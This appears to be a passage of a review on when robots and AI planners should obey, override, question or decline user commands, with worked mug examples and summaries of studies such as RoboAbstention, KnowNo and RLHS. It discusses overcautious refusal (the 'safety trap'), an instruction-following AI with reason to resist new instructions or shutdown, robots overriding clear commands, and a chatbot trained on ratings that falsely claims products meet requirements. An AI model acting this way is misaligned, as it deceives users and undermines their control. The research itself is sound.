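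Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn that a robot will be hard to correct if it has too much confidence in its own estimates and useless if it has too little.

In both models, the person knows everything relevant. In a real home, a user on the sofa knows whether they are about to paint or have tea, but only the robot in the kitchen can see which mug holds the paintbrushes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when the person and the robot each have private information, the best policy may involve the robot acting without permission, even if the person is perfectly rational.

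In their example, an assistant has a program for deleting some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the program is the old kind or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

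If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to 1.75. The old program can do little harm, so the assistant loses little by skipping the question. The question also becomes more useful, because the user knows it concerns the new program.

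Garber and colleagues found cases where a better-informed user gives the assistant less reason to defer, and others where the assistant defers less when the two can exchange limited messages.

Even when a robot has no doubt about what its user meant, it may also disobey to prevent harm if it has information the user lacks. Researchers call this *intelligent disobedience*. Hornig (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, describes a "safety trap", in which a machine avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves the person's goal. For example, a robot might refuse to carry hot tea because the tea might spill. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that a machine's freedom to disobey should match its level of autonomy, but notes that grammar checkers, which have very little autonomy, already correct people's writing without permission.

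### Literal and pedagogic users

A robot's estimate also depends on why it thinks the user chose those words. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a *literal* person, who just pursues a goal, from a *pedagogic* person, who also tries to show the robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are teaching. Both robots infer intentions, so "literal robot" here does not mean one that sticks to the literal reading of a command.

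In one example, a robot watches somebody walk to a destination and tries to work out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. A pedagogic robot expects this, so when it sees somebody on the pavement, it concludes that the grass is forbidden. If that person was literal and just happened to take the pavement, the robot's conclusion is far too strong.

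Something similar could happen when a user says "Bring me the mug". A pedagogic robot may reason that anyone who wanted the blue mug would have said so, and become very confident that the user wants the green one. A literal robot would rely more on the user's habits.

Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff they share. Milli and Dragan proved that:

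U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with the same person.
- H₁ is a person who has adapted to R₀, so H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- R₀ is by definition the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with that person.

When the robot is wrong about the person, a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. A developer who doesn't know which kind of user the robot will have therefore risks less by assuming users are literal. But the payoff is highest when both robot and person are pedagogic, so the proof alone isn't enough to decide which robot to build.

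Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants, recruited online. Each participant moved through a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants only had to earn points. Others knew that a learner would watch their route, and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The literal and pedagogic robots had to infer from each route which of the eight sets of rules applied.

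As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with participants who weren't trying to teach. But the literal robot also did slightly better with participants who were trying to teach, where the pedagogic robot should have had the advantage. That difference was not statistically significant, so the pedagogic robot showed no advantage even in the conditions designed for it.

Part of the reason is that people differ. The pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the people who were trying to teach, and the literal model better described 89.7% of the others. When the researchers simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's barely changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so the real participants must also have departed from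 the model in ways that nobody has identified.

### Better predictions can give worse inferences

As a remedy, Milli and Dragan tried giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, but its inferences didn't improve. The new model, a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, predicted participants' behaviour far better than either did alone.

They also proved that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse for inferring what they want. Their counterexample can be restated with mugs. Suppose a user makes nine requests. In the three for the blue mug, the user says "blue" twice and "the mug" once. In the six for the green mug, the user says "green" four times and "the mug" twice. The robot wrongly starts by assuming that the user is equally likely to want either mug.

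In Model A, the user says just "the mug" in a third of requests for either mug, which is exactly what the real user does. Model B wrongly raises that to two thirds for the green mug, so Model A predicts the user's words better. But when the robot hears "the mug", Model A gives each mug a probability of one half, while Model B gives green a probability of two thirds, which happens to be correct. Model B's error about the user's words cancels out the robot's error about how often the user wants each mug.

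To find out whether a robot understands its users, a developer therefore has to compare the robot's inferences with what the users wanted, and not only measure how well it predicts their words.

These data are routes through a coloured grid, not spoken commands. The ranking of payoffs also applies to speech, because the proof covers any situation in which the person and the robot share a payoff. The experimental result is less certain to apply. People have much more practice at choosing words for a listener than at choosing tiles for one, so it may be safer for a robot to infer more from a user's words than their literal meaning. But users probably differ in how carefully they speak, and that variation made the pedagogic robot perform worse. A robot still has little reason to doubt a user who says "blue", since either kind of user would normally say it only when they wanted the blue mug.

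### A user who cannot correct the robot

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) defend the pedagogic robot, which they call "pragmatic". They argue that a literal robot with a strong prior can leave the person with no way to correct it.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, the person's intended shape requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows either a block at the side or one on top. Let b be the robot's prior for the intended shape. If the person places a block at the side, the literal robot's probability for that shape rises to at most:

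2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the result is only 0.33, so the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. This happens whenever b is below one third. Placing the block on top would only confirm the robot's mistake, so no move can lead to the shape the person planned.

The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to make that clear. It therefore treats the block at the side as a deliberate signal and builds the intended shape. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this makes the robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. Their proof applies only to tasks where a single action can reveal the goal, and they tested the method on a simple block-building task. Their work shows that accuracy isn't the only consideration, because users also need a way to get the robot to do the less likely thing. It doesn't overturn the finding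 that a literal robot was at least as accurate with real participants.

The robot with a 99% prior for green and a 2% slip rate has the same defect, since a user who says "blue" once gets the green mug. If the user repeats "blue" and the robot treats the two possible slips as independent, the posterior for green falls from 67% to about 4%, and the robot brings the blue mug. If it assumes that a confused user will repeat the error, the posterior stays at 67% and it still brings the green mug. Owners may therefore care as much about how a robot responds to repetition as about how often it overrides them.

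### Instruction-following as a goal for AI

Researchers who worry about much more capable AI systems face the same choice between words and intentions. Seth Herd argues that the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, should aim to follow instructions rather than promote human values. In his version, which he calls "do what I mean and check", the system works out what the user probably meant and checks with them if it has conflicting interpretations or if the likely consequences exceed a set threshold.

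Herd compares this to how a good employee behaves. When asked for a report, the employee confirms which report the boss wants and when it is due. The employee doesn't clear the boss's calendar for a month without asking, even if they are certain that the boss deep down wants a holiday.

Milli and colleagues' optimal robot learns what people want and gives them that, whereas Herd's system learns what people tend to mean by what they say. The two would treat a slip of the tongue in much the same way. But if a user means "blue" and would be happier with green, the optimal robot brings the green mug, while Herd's system brings the blue one or asks.

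Herd's main argument is practical. Developers don't have to settle what is good for humanity before they switch the system on, and "stop" is just another instruction. Commercial pressure points the same way, because customers will mostly pay for AI that does what they personally ask. He later listed several problems with the idea:

- A system that is determined to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist a new one. Herd suggests ranking shutdown first, openness to future instructions second and the current task third, but admits that this feels like a clumsy hack.
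- Somebody has to decide whose instructions count, and what happens if two people disagree or an impostor gives orders. A household robot faces this as soon as a child or a guest speaks to it.
- People can give foolish or malicious instructions, and a system that follows them faithfully will do harm.
- Developers also train AI systems to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. In a system that remembers its own conclusions, these goals may compete with obedience, and the outcome is difficult to predict.

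Herd now considers the approach harder than he first thought, but still easier than giving AI the right values. One objection is that obedience can't supply judgement the user lacks. When the user can't quickly check an answer, such as advice on whom to vote for, the system may simply say what the user wants to hear. The objection is weaker for kitchen tasks such as fetching a mug, because the user can see which mug the robot brought.

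Anca Dragan, a co-author of both Milli papers who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, has changed her mind about the main difficulty. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she recalled worrying a decade earlier that a robot sent to clean a room would destroy a carefully built house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about it. Current language models have that information, but she now worries that training doesn't directly reward them for acting on it. Training rewards whatever developers manage to extract from human feedback, which may be something else.

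Asking the model what people would want is promising but not yet reliable. In Dragan's example, a model opposed an ethically dubious plan when prompted for an answer with an explanation, but endorsed it when prompted for only yes or no. She recommends that systems stay uncertain about what people want instead of settling on a single best guess. That would help when the feedback fits several explanations, but not when it is consistently wrong.

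## Asking, declining or guessing when a command is faulty

A robot that is unsure about a command can ask the user or decline and explain why, instead of guessing. For example, if the command could refer to either a blue mug or a green one, the robot can ask, "Do you mean the blue one?" A question settles most doubts, but it interrupts the user, and a robot that asks too often is of little use.

### When a question is worth its cost

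Let q be the probability of the robot's best guess, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a question. If the robot acts on its best guess, its expected cost is (1 − q)L. If it asks and the user answers correctly, the cost is just c. The robot should therefore ask when

(1 − q)L > c

or, equivalently, when q is below 1 − c/L.

Suppose bringing the wrong mug carries a penalty of 5 and asking a question carries a penalty of 1, so the robot asks whenever q, the probability that its best guess is right, is below 0.8. For the user with a slip rate of 2% and a context prior of 0.99 for green, the robot that heard "blue" gave the green mug a probability of 0.669. Acting on that guess would carry an average penalty of 0.331 × 5 = 1.66, so the robot asks. With a prior of 0.90, its best guess was the blue mug, at 0.845. The average penalty for acting is now 0.155 × 5 = 0.78, so the robot brings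 the blue mug without asking.

In the first case, asking is much better than always overriding or always obeying. The robot hears "blue" 296 times in 10,000 requests. Always overriding leads to 98 mistakes and a total penalty of 490, while always obeying leads to 198 mistakes and a total penalty of 990. Asking every time brings a total penalty of 296, and the user always gets the right mug.

If a wrong mug has a cost of 10, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the robot also asks when its best guess has a probability of 0.845. With a prior of 0.90, it hears "blue" in 1,160 of 10,000 requests and asks every time, although the user said the right colour in 980 of them. Asking still has a lower total cost, 1,160 compared with 1,800 for the 180 wrong mugs the robot would bring if it obeyed. But the user has to confirm every correct request for the blue mug and none for the green mug. The tenth such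 question is probably more annoying than the first, so a fixed cost of 1 per question may be too low.

A better model of how the user talks makes many of these questions unnecessary. For example, suppose the user names a colour in 30% of requests for green and 90% of requests for blue. If the robot's model includes this habit, then with a prior of 0.90, hearing "blue" raises the probability of the blue mug to 0.942, and the robot acts even if the penalty for a mistake is 10.

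As in the off-switch example, wrong answers make asking less worthwhile. If the robot's confidence is 0.845 and the penalty for a mistake is 10, a question is no longer worth asking once the user answers more than 5.5% of such questions wrongly.

When nobody is around to answer a question, the robot has to guess, and its two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. A user who asked clearly for the blue mug and got the green one may be angrier than a user who misspoke and got what they said. Suppose a wrong override carries a penalty of 10 and wrong obedience a penalty of 4. If the probability that the user wants the green mug is 0.669, the average penalty is 3.31 for bringing the green mug and 2.68 for bringing the blue one, so the robot should obey even though it thinks the user probably misspoke. With these penalties, it should override only if the probability of green exceeds 10/14, or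 about 0.71. Developers can therefore protect clear commands simply by setting a higher penalty for wrong overrides.

Choosing whether to ask, decline or guess requires well-calibrated probabilities. A planner built on a language model will readily produce a plan, but its confidence in that plan may be far too high or too low.

### Sorting commands by how much the plans vary

One solution is to run the language model several times and check whether its choice stays the same. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) used this method to classify commands as clear, ambiguous or infeasible.

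For each command, the system makes 15 plans, each time giving the model a different selection of worked examples and listing the objects in the scene in a different order. If the command is "pick a block" and the blocks are red, yellow and blue, the model may choose different blocks in different plans. The system converts the chosen words into lists of numbers that reflect their meanings, then measures the average distance between the lists. A large distance indicates that the command is uncertain.

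The system then tells the model what kind of robot it is controlling and asks whether that robot can do the task. If the answer is yes, the system treats the command as ambiguous and asks the user a question. Otherwise it treats the command as infeasible. The same command can fall into different categories depending on the robot. If a user says "he looks tired, can you help him?", a cooking robot should make coffee, a massage robot should ask for details, and a cleaning robot can't help.

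Using InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the system correctly classified 71% of about 5,200 commands for these three kinds of robot. The better of two earlier methods got 53%. Park and colleagues also trained a small language model, BERT, to classify commands directly. After training on 1,000 labelled examples, it got 93% right, but when they trained it on commands for two kinds of robot and tested it on the third, its accuracy fell to 33%, about the level of random guessing.

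The system handles clear commands less well. Park and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold at the 80th percentile of a sample of clear commands, so one in five of those commands exceeds it by design, and the next step can only classify them as ambiguous or infeasible. They also prompt the model to consider the ambiguity of every command, including clear ones.

In a simulated tabletop test, the robot asked questions about 72% of the ambiguous commands and 27% of the clear ones. The questions raised success from 17% to 56% on ambiguous commands, but only from 38% to 40% on clear ones. An earlier method with the same language model asked about 88% of both kinds, so it hardly distinguished between them.

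Those rates look worse when most commands are clear. Suppose 17 of every 100 commands are faulty, as in Nishikawa and colleagues' desktop experiment. A robot with the tabletop rates would ask about 12 of the faulty ones and 22 of the clear ones, so nearly two thirds of its questions would be unnecessary. (The two experiments used different commands, so this is only a rough guide.)

Like SIFToM, the method probably can't detect when a user says "blue" but means green. If one blue mug is in view, nearly all 15 of the model's plans will use it, and the system will classify the command as clear.

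### A calibrated list of options

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) instead presents a system, KnowNo, that corrects for errors in the language model's confidence. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

In one of their examples, a user tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

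1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, which gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score is above a cutoff.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the list.

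The system calculates the cutoff from N example situations in which people have marked the correct option. If the developer accepts a failure rate of ε, the system picks the highest cutoff that keeps the correct option on the list in at least (N + 1)(1 − ε) of the examples, rounded up. With 99 examples and an accepted failure rate of 10%, that is 90 examples.

Suppose the cutoff turns out to be 0.2 and the robot's scores equal the mug posteriors. With scores of 0.845 for blue and 0.155 for green, only the blue mug stays on the list, and the robot brings it. With scores of 0.669 and 0.331, both mugs stay, and the robot asks. A cutoff of 0.15 would make it ask in both cases. The cutoff therefore works much like the ratio of penalties in the asking rule, but the developer chooses a success rate instead of setting penalties for questions and mistakes.

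Ren and colleagues proved that the robot then completes at least the chosen share of tasks. The basic guarantee is an average over all the example sets the developer might have collected, so they used 400 examples and tightened the calibration to make the guarantee hold with 99% probability for the set in use. They also extended the guarantee to plans with several steps by scoring each plan by its least confident step. In their experiments, KnowNo met its targets with 10 to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

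The guarantee holds even if the language model's confidence scores are unreliable, though the lists then get longer and the robot asks more often. It depends on the person answering correctly and on new situations resembling the calibration examples. A robot calibrated in a laboratory kitchen has no guarantee in a family's home, where the objects and habits are different.

A more serious weakness, for a user who wants the blue mug, is that the guarantee is an average over all commands. If the user wants the green mug 99% of the time, a robot that brings it whatever it hears is right 99% of the time and meets a 98% target. If KnowNo used the mug posteriors as its scores and a large sample of this user's requests for calibration, a 98% target would put the cutoff at 0.669. On hearing "blue", the robot would keep only the green mug on its list and bring it without asking. Raising the target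 to 99.5% would lower the cutoff to 0.331, and the robot would ask. A developer who wants to protect rare but clear commands should check the success rate on those commands separately, because the robot can meet the overall target while failing on all of them.

The guarantee also counts every failure equally. Choosing the wrong mug and microwaving a metal bowl each count as one failed task, although only the second can start a fire.

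### Planners that seldom hold back

CLARA and KnowNo add mechanisms to a language model because the model tends to act when it should ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) measured how strong that tendency is in newer models. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, contains 6,069 instructions that all call for *abstention*, which means declining or asking instead of acting.

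The researchers started with 1,250 photographs from five collections of robot and first-person images. A vision-language model listed the objects in each photograph, with their positions and states, and some objects that were absent. Fixed rules then picked out combinations that would cause problems, such as two bowls of the same colour, and templates turned these into instructions. Six vision-language models received each photograph and instruction and described what they would do as the robot, without controlling a real one. Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, classified each reply as acting or abstaining. Its classifications matched those of human judges for 97.5% of the 200 replies checked.

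Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall rate, abstaining on 39.0% of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4%, Llama 4 Maverick on 18.8%, GPT-5.4 on 12.9% and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google designed for planning robot actions, abstained on only 16.5%.

The table gives abstention rates in percent for each kind of instruction. The averages cover all six models and come from the counts that Yeke and colleagues published.

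| Problem | Example | Instructions | Average | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck | 1,250 | 41.3 | 75.2 |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7 | 36.3 |
| Missing ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 17.9 | 44.8 |
| Too little detail | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0 | 20.5 |
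| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 11.6 | 28.5 |
| Physically impossible | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9.3 | 26.0 |
| Several matching objects | Move "the wooden block", with several in view | 420 | 2.6 | 6.0 |

The models were far more likely to abstain when the object was missing than when several objects matched the description. GPT-5.4 did not abstain on any of the 420 ambiguous instructions. If asked for "the mug" in a kitchen with a blue mug and a green mug, these planners would nearly always pick one and proceed.

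Guessing isn't always a mistake. If the user wants something to drink from and either mug will do, a guess does no harm, and under the asking rule the robot should guess. RoboAbstention counts any guess as a failure. It also tests each instruction with a single photograph and no history, so a model can't use the user's habits. It can also penalise a model for proposing to find a missing object and then carry on, although a household robot might sensibly open a cupboard to look. The 2.6% rate shows that models rarely ask, but it doesn't measure how often their guesses would have annoyed users.

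Other failures are harder to excuse. Yeke and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Mini to sort GPT-5.4's mistakes by type. In the largest group, 964 cases, GPT-5.4 chose arbitrarily between possible targets. In another 430, it invented an object that wasn't in the photograph, such as a red card next to a box, and described handing it over. In 188, it planned a physical test that the robot had no sensor for, such as squeezing an object to feel whether it was soft.

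More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of the instructions with reasoning off, 14.8% at the low setting, 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons for longer finds more workarounds. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 differed little, abstaining on 12.5% to 14.2% of the instructions.

### What a warning in the prompt changes

The standard prompt in these tests told the model to be "action-oriented" and to respond as a robot attempting the task. It never mentioned that declining was acceptable. Yeke and colleagues then tried three other prompts on 1,000 of the instructions, with these abstention rates in percent:

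| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| With rules on when to abstain | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| With worked examples | 90.5 | 76.0 |
| With rules and examples | 93.6 | 88.6 |

Such a large change from a few paragraphs of text suggests that the models could already recognise many of these problems but interpreted the standard prompt as an instruction to act. In the new prompts, the rules describe the benchmark's eight kinds of problem almost one by one, and the worked examples include one of each, so the models might be more likely to miss a problem that nobody thought to list. The prompt with examples also includes permission to abstain, so its results don't isolate the effect of the examples.

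The bigger gap is that Yeke and colleagues never tested valid instructions. One of the worked examples is a clear request for a blue sponge next to a sink, which the model should carry out, but every instruction in the test calls for abstention. A robot that refused everything would score 100%. The jump to about 90% could therefore have come with no loss on clear commands, or the robot could now be asking for confirmation even on clear requests, such as one for the blue mug. Testing the same prompts on a few hundred ordinary requests would have shown which.

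The prompt that combines rules and examples also tells the model to abstain from anything that creates an avoidable safety risk. Asking the user a question isn't enough protection, because the answer doesn't remove the danger. If the user confirms that they want the metal bowl in the microwave, the command is clear, but the robot should still decline. It should explain why, so that the user knows what it decided, instead of quietly microwaving the plastic bowl. RoboAbstention contains only harmless instructions, so its results don't show whether this rule works.

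### Giving up too early

A robot that can't find an object may just not have looked properly. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *VLN-NF*, using simulated robots in scans of real buildings. They cite a psychology experiment in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven attempts, so people will probably sometimes tell a household robot that the mug is in the kitchen when it isn't.

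One study took instructions that sent a robot to an object in a particular room and used a language model to write a second version of each, replacing the object with a plausible one that wasn't there. An object detector checked every view of the room to confirm that the new object was absent. For example, "turn off the exhaust fan" in a laundry room became "sit on the stool", though the room had no stool. People who checked a sample of the new instructions found errors in fewer than 2% of them. The robot had to reach the room, search it and report "found" or "not found". The main test used buildings that the robots hadn't seen in training, and half of its 1,436 instructions were feasible.

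Standard navigation robots cannot report that an object is missing, so Su and colleagues added a "not found" option to an existing one called DUET. They warn that this can make it give up too early. DUET learns by imitating example searches. There are many reasonable ways to search a room, and the examples don't clearly mark when a search is complete, so the robot learns to end searches without learning what justifies ending them.

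DUET reached the right room in 53.8% of the tests, and in 33.8% it both reached the room and made the right decision. On average it saw 69.5% of the objects in the room. Su and colleagues' system, ROAM, uses DUET to reach the room, then hands over to a language model, which receives estimates of how much open space lies in each direction. The cheaper version of ROAM reached the room in 58.6% of the tests, and in 37.6% it also made the right decision. It saw 82.1% of the objects.

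These figures imply that once in the right room, DUET decided correctly 63% of the time and ROAM 64%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. ROAM searched more thoroughly, but this hardly improved its decisions.

A short calculation shows why seeing 70% of a room isn't enough. Suppose the user is right about the room six times out of seven, the mug is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and the robot always recognises a mug it sees. After the robot has seen a fraction C of the room without finding the mug, the probability that the mug is there after all is:

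6(1 − C) / (6(1 − C) + 1)

At DUET's average coverage, a robot that reports "not found" has a 65% chance of being wrong. At ROAM's coverage the chance is 52%, and the robot has to see 95% of the room to bring it down to 23%. In Su and colleagues' test, half of the objects were missing, so giving up early does much less harm there than it would in this imaginary home.

Su and colleagues also looked at cases where ROAM wrongly reported that an object was missing. The robot had failed to reach the right room in 55.7% of these cases, had trouble recognising the object in 31.0%, and searched poorly in the remaining 13.3%. They don't report how often these false alarms happened, or how often DUET made the same mistake. In each false alarm, the robot fails to carry out a clear command, for example by telling the user that there is no blue mug when it is behind the kettle.

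Developers can also build this check into the VLA that moves the arm, and Su and colleagues cite research on false premises in such models. A VLA with this training should notice that there is no blue mug, tell the user or suggest the green one, and then act on the reply. A VLA that questioned every request would detect every missing mug, so the developer also has to put the blue mug back on the counter, ask for it again, and compare how often the robot brings it before and after the training.

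## How labels and rewards can teach the wrong rule

Developers usually train a robot to decide when to override a user, rather than writing the rule by hand. They collect commands, assign a label or reward to each possible response, and let training find a rule that scores well. If the labels or rewards are wrong, or the mix of commands is unrealistic, the rule that scores best may make the robot disobey clear commands.

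### When an annotator guesses what the user meant

Suppose a developer records people talking to a robot and asks annotators to mark which mug each person wanted. An annotator reads "Bring me the blue mug", sees in the log that this user nearly always drinks from the green one, and marks green. If the user did want the blue mug, training on that label rewards the robot for disobeying.

A few wrong guesses by annotators do little damage if the robot learns the most common label for each request. Suppose a user wants the green mug 90% of the time and the blue mug otherwise, and names the wrong mug 2% of the time. In 1,000 requests, this user says "blue" 116 times, 98 times correctly and 18 times by mistake. The robot will still bring the blue mug when it hears "blue" unless annotators wrongly label at least 41 of the 98 correct requests as green. But if the annotators all follow the same rule,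 such as "when in doubt, go by habit", they will make the same kind of error and could easily mislabel that many.

Language models now do some of this guessing. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used them to complete vague instructions before training. The method builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers what a person cares about from demonstrations. MIT's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* gives the example of a robot putting coffee on the desk of someone in a video call without getting too close to them or their laptop. A user might guide the robot's arm along a wide curve and say only "Stay away", without specifying whether it should avoid the laptop, the table or the person in the call.

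Masked IRL has three steps:

1. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points, then completes the instruction, for example as "Stay away from the laptop".
2. A second language model goes through the 19 numbers that describe the scene, such as the laptop's coordinates, and marks each as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction.
3. Training fits a reward function to the demonstrations, with a penalty if changing an irrelevant number changes the reward.

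For each scene s in a demonstration with instruction ℓ, the penalty is:

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here r is the reward function, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same scene with random noise added to its j-th number. The mask mⱼ is 1 if that number is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the irrelevant numbers, but this worked poorly when the language model had marked the wrong ones. With a penalty, the reward function can still use a number that the model wrongly marked as irrelevant.

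The researchers measured how often each reward function scored the better of two robot movements higher. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an earlier method that simply gave the reward function the instruction, and the earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it. The researchers also tested Masked IRL on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. In that test, the gap between the movements selected and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller with Masked IRL than with the earlier method.

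When instructions were vague, the language model's suggestions included the right clarification 76.4% of the time. Hwang and colleagues also measured how well the model identified the relevant numbers, using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.670 with vague instructions, 0.783 with clarified ones and 0.882 with clear ones, so clarification closed about half the gap between vague and clear instructions.

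These results are probably optimistic. The researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification to train the reward functions, but a developer couldn't identify that round without already knowing what users meant. The test of vague instructions covered only six preferences, each about a single object. The researchers also instructed the model to keep the user's exact words, so the method can fill a gap in an instruction but is unlikely to correct a user who says "laptop" and means "table".

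### When the user accepts the wrong mug

A developer can do without annotators by rewarding the robot whenever the user seems satisfied. But if a user in a hurry asks for the blue mug, gets the green one, and takes it without comment, the robot receives the full reward for a mistake.

Let a be the share of wrong mugs that the user accepts. For the user with the 90% habit, a robot that hears "blue" should give the blue mug a probability of 0.845. If every accepted mug earns 1, the average rewards are:

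- blue: 0.845 + 0.155a
- green: 0.155 + 0.845a

Fetching the blue mug earns 0.69 × (1 − a) more reward on average than fetching the green one, where a is the share of wrong mugs the user accepts, so acceptance alone never makes green the better choice. But if the user accepts 90% of wrong mugs, the difference shrinks to 0.069. If the developer also adds a reward of 0.07 for quick delivery, the robot learns to grab the green mug whenever it is closer.

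Simple rewards often leave out something that matters. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagine a robot waiter that earns one point per dish and has a reason to hurry. It might knock over a cabinet of wine, serve half-empty plates, or bring dishes nobody at the table wants.

Users may also accept a mug because of something the robot told them. If it falsely claims that the blue mug is in the dishwasher, the user may be content with the green one until they find the blue one in the cupboard. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in shopping chatbots. They trained one with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, but they used a language model in place of human customers. The language model rated each conversation as soon as it ended, before a customer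 could find out whether the product was suitable. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try this chatbot or an alternative. Those who used the RLHF chatbot rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average after the conversation, but only 2.65 once buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the item, was 64%. A household robot could more easily mislead a user about what is in another room than about the colour of a mug the user can see.

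### When a question scores worse than a guess

Suppose a user says "Bring me the mug", and an annotator compares two recordings. In one, the robot asks which mug the user wants, and in the other it brings a mug immediately. The second looks more helpful, so the annotator may prefer it even if the robot was guessing.

Under the asking rule, a question is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is smaller than the expected penalty for a mistake. If annotators mark a question down as heavily as choosing the wrong mug, asking is never worthwhile.

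Leaving questions out of the reward doesn't solve the problem. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated household robot to serve a user who wants a particular green cup but only says "the cup". When they rewarded task progress but not good questions, the robot performed close to random. They then had a language model score every action and question, using the simulator's record of which cup the user wanted. The resulting robot beat every alternative by at least 40.3% in unfamiliar homes and 19.1% on tasks that called for more questions than those in training. It also succeeded more often when allowed more questions.

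For chatbots, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes judging a question by the conversation that follows. A simulated user answers the question, then checks whether the final response matches what they meant. If asking the question and answering directly lead to equally good results, the direct answer ranks higher. Scoring a robot this way would reward it for asking a question when it would otherwise have brought the wrong mug, but not for querying a clear command it was about to carry out correctly.

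### When the training data contain too many slips

Users misspeak so rarely that a developer who wants a robot to handle slips will probably collect them on purpose. The following numbers are illustrative. At home, the user has a slip rate of 2% and wants the green mug 90% of the time. In the training data the user wants green equally often, but 20% of the commands are mislabelled. The robot learns the 20% slip rate from those data. When it hears "blue", its two products are:

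- green: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
- blue: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

The posterior probability of green is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.692, so the robot brings the green mug. It also brings the green mug when it hears "green", so it never brings the blue one. The table compares it with a literal robot over 1,000 requests at home.

| User wants | User says | Requests | Literal robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
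| Green | "Green" | 882 | Right | Right |
| Green | "Blue" | 18 | Wrong | Right |
| Blue | "Blue" | 98 | Right | Wrong |
| Blue | "Green" | 2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Total errors** | | **1,000** | **20** | **100** |

Training has fixed 18 slips but made the robot disobey 98 clear commands. The robot overrides commands that go against a habit when the habit's frequency exceeds one minus the slip rate, so for a 90% habit this happens once mislabelled commands make up more than 10% of the training data.

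An ordinary test may not reveal the problem. If the developer tests both robots on commands held back from the same collection, the trained robot is right 90% of the time and the literal one only 80%, so the training looks like a success. At home the trained robot is still right 90% of the time, because that is how often the user wants green, but the literal robot's score has risen to 98%.

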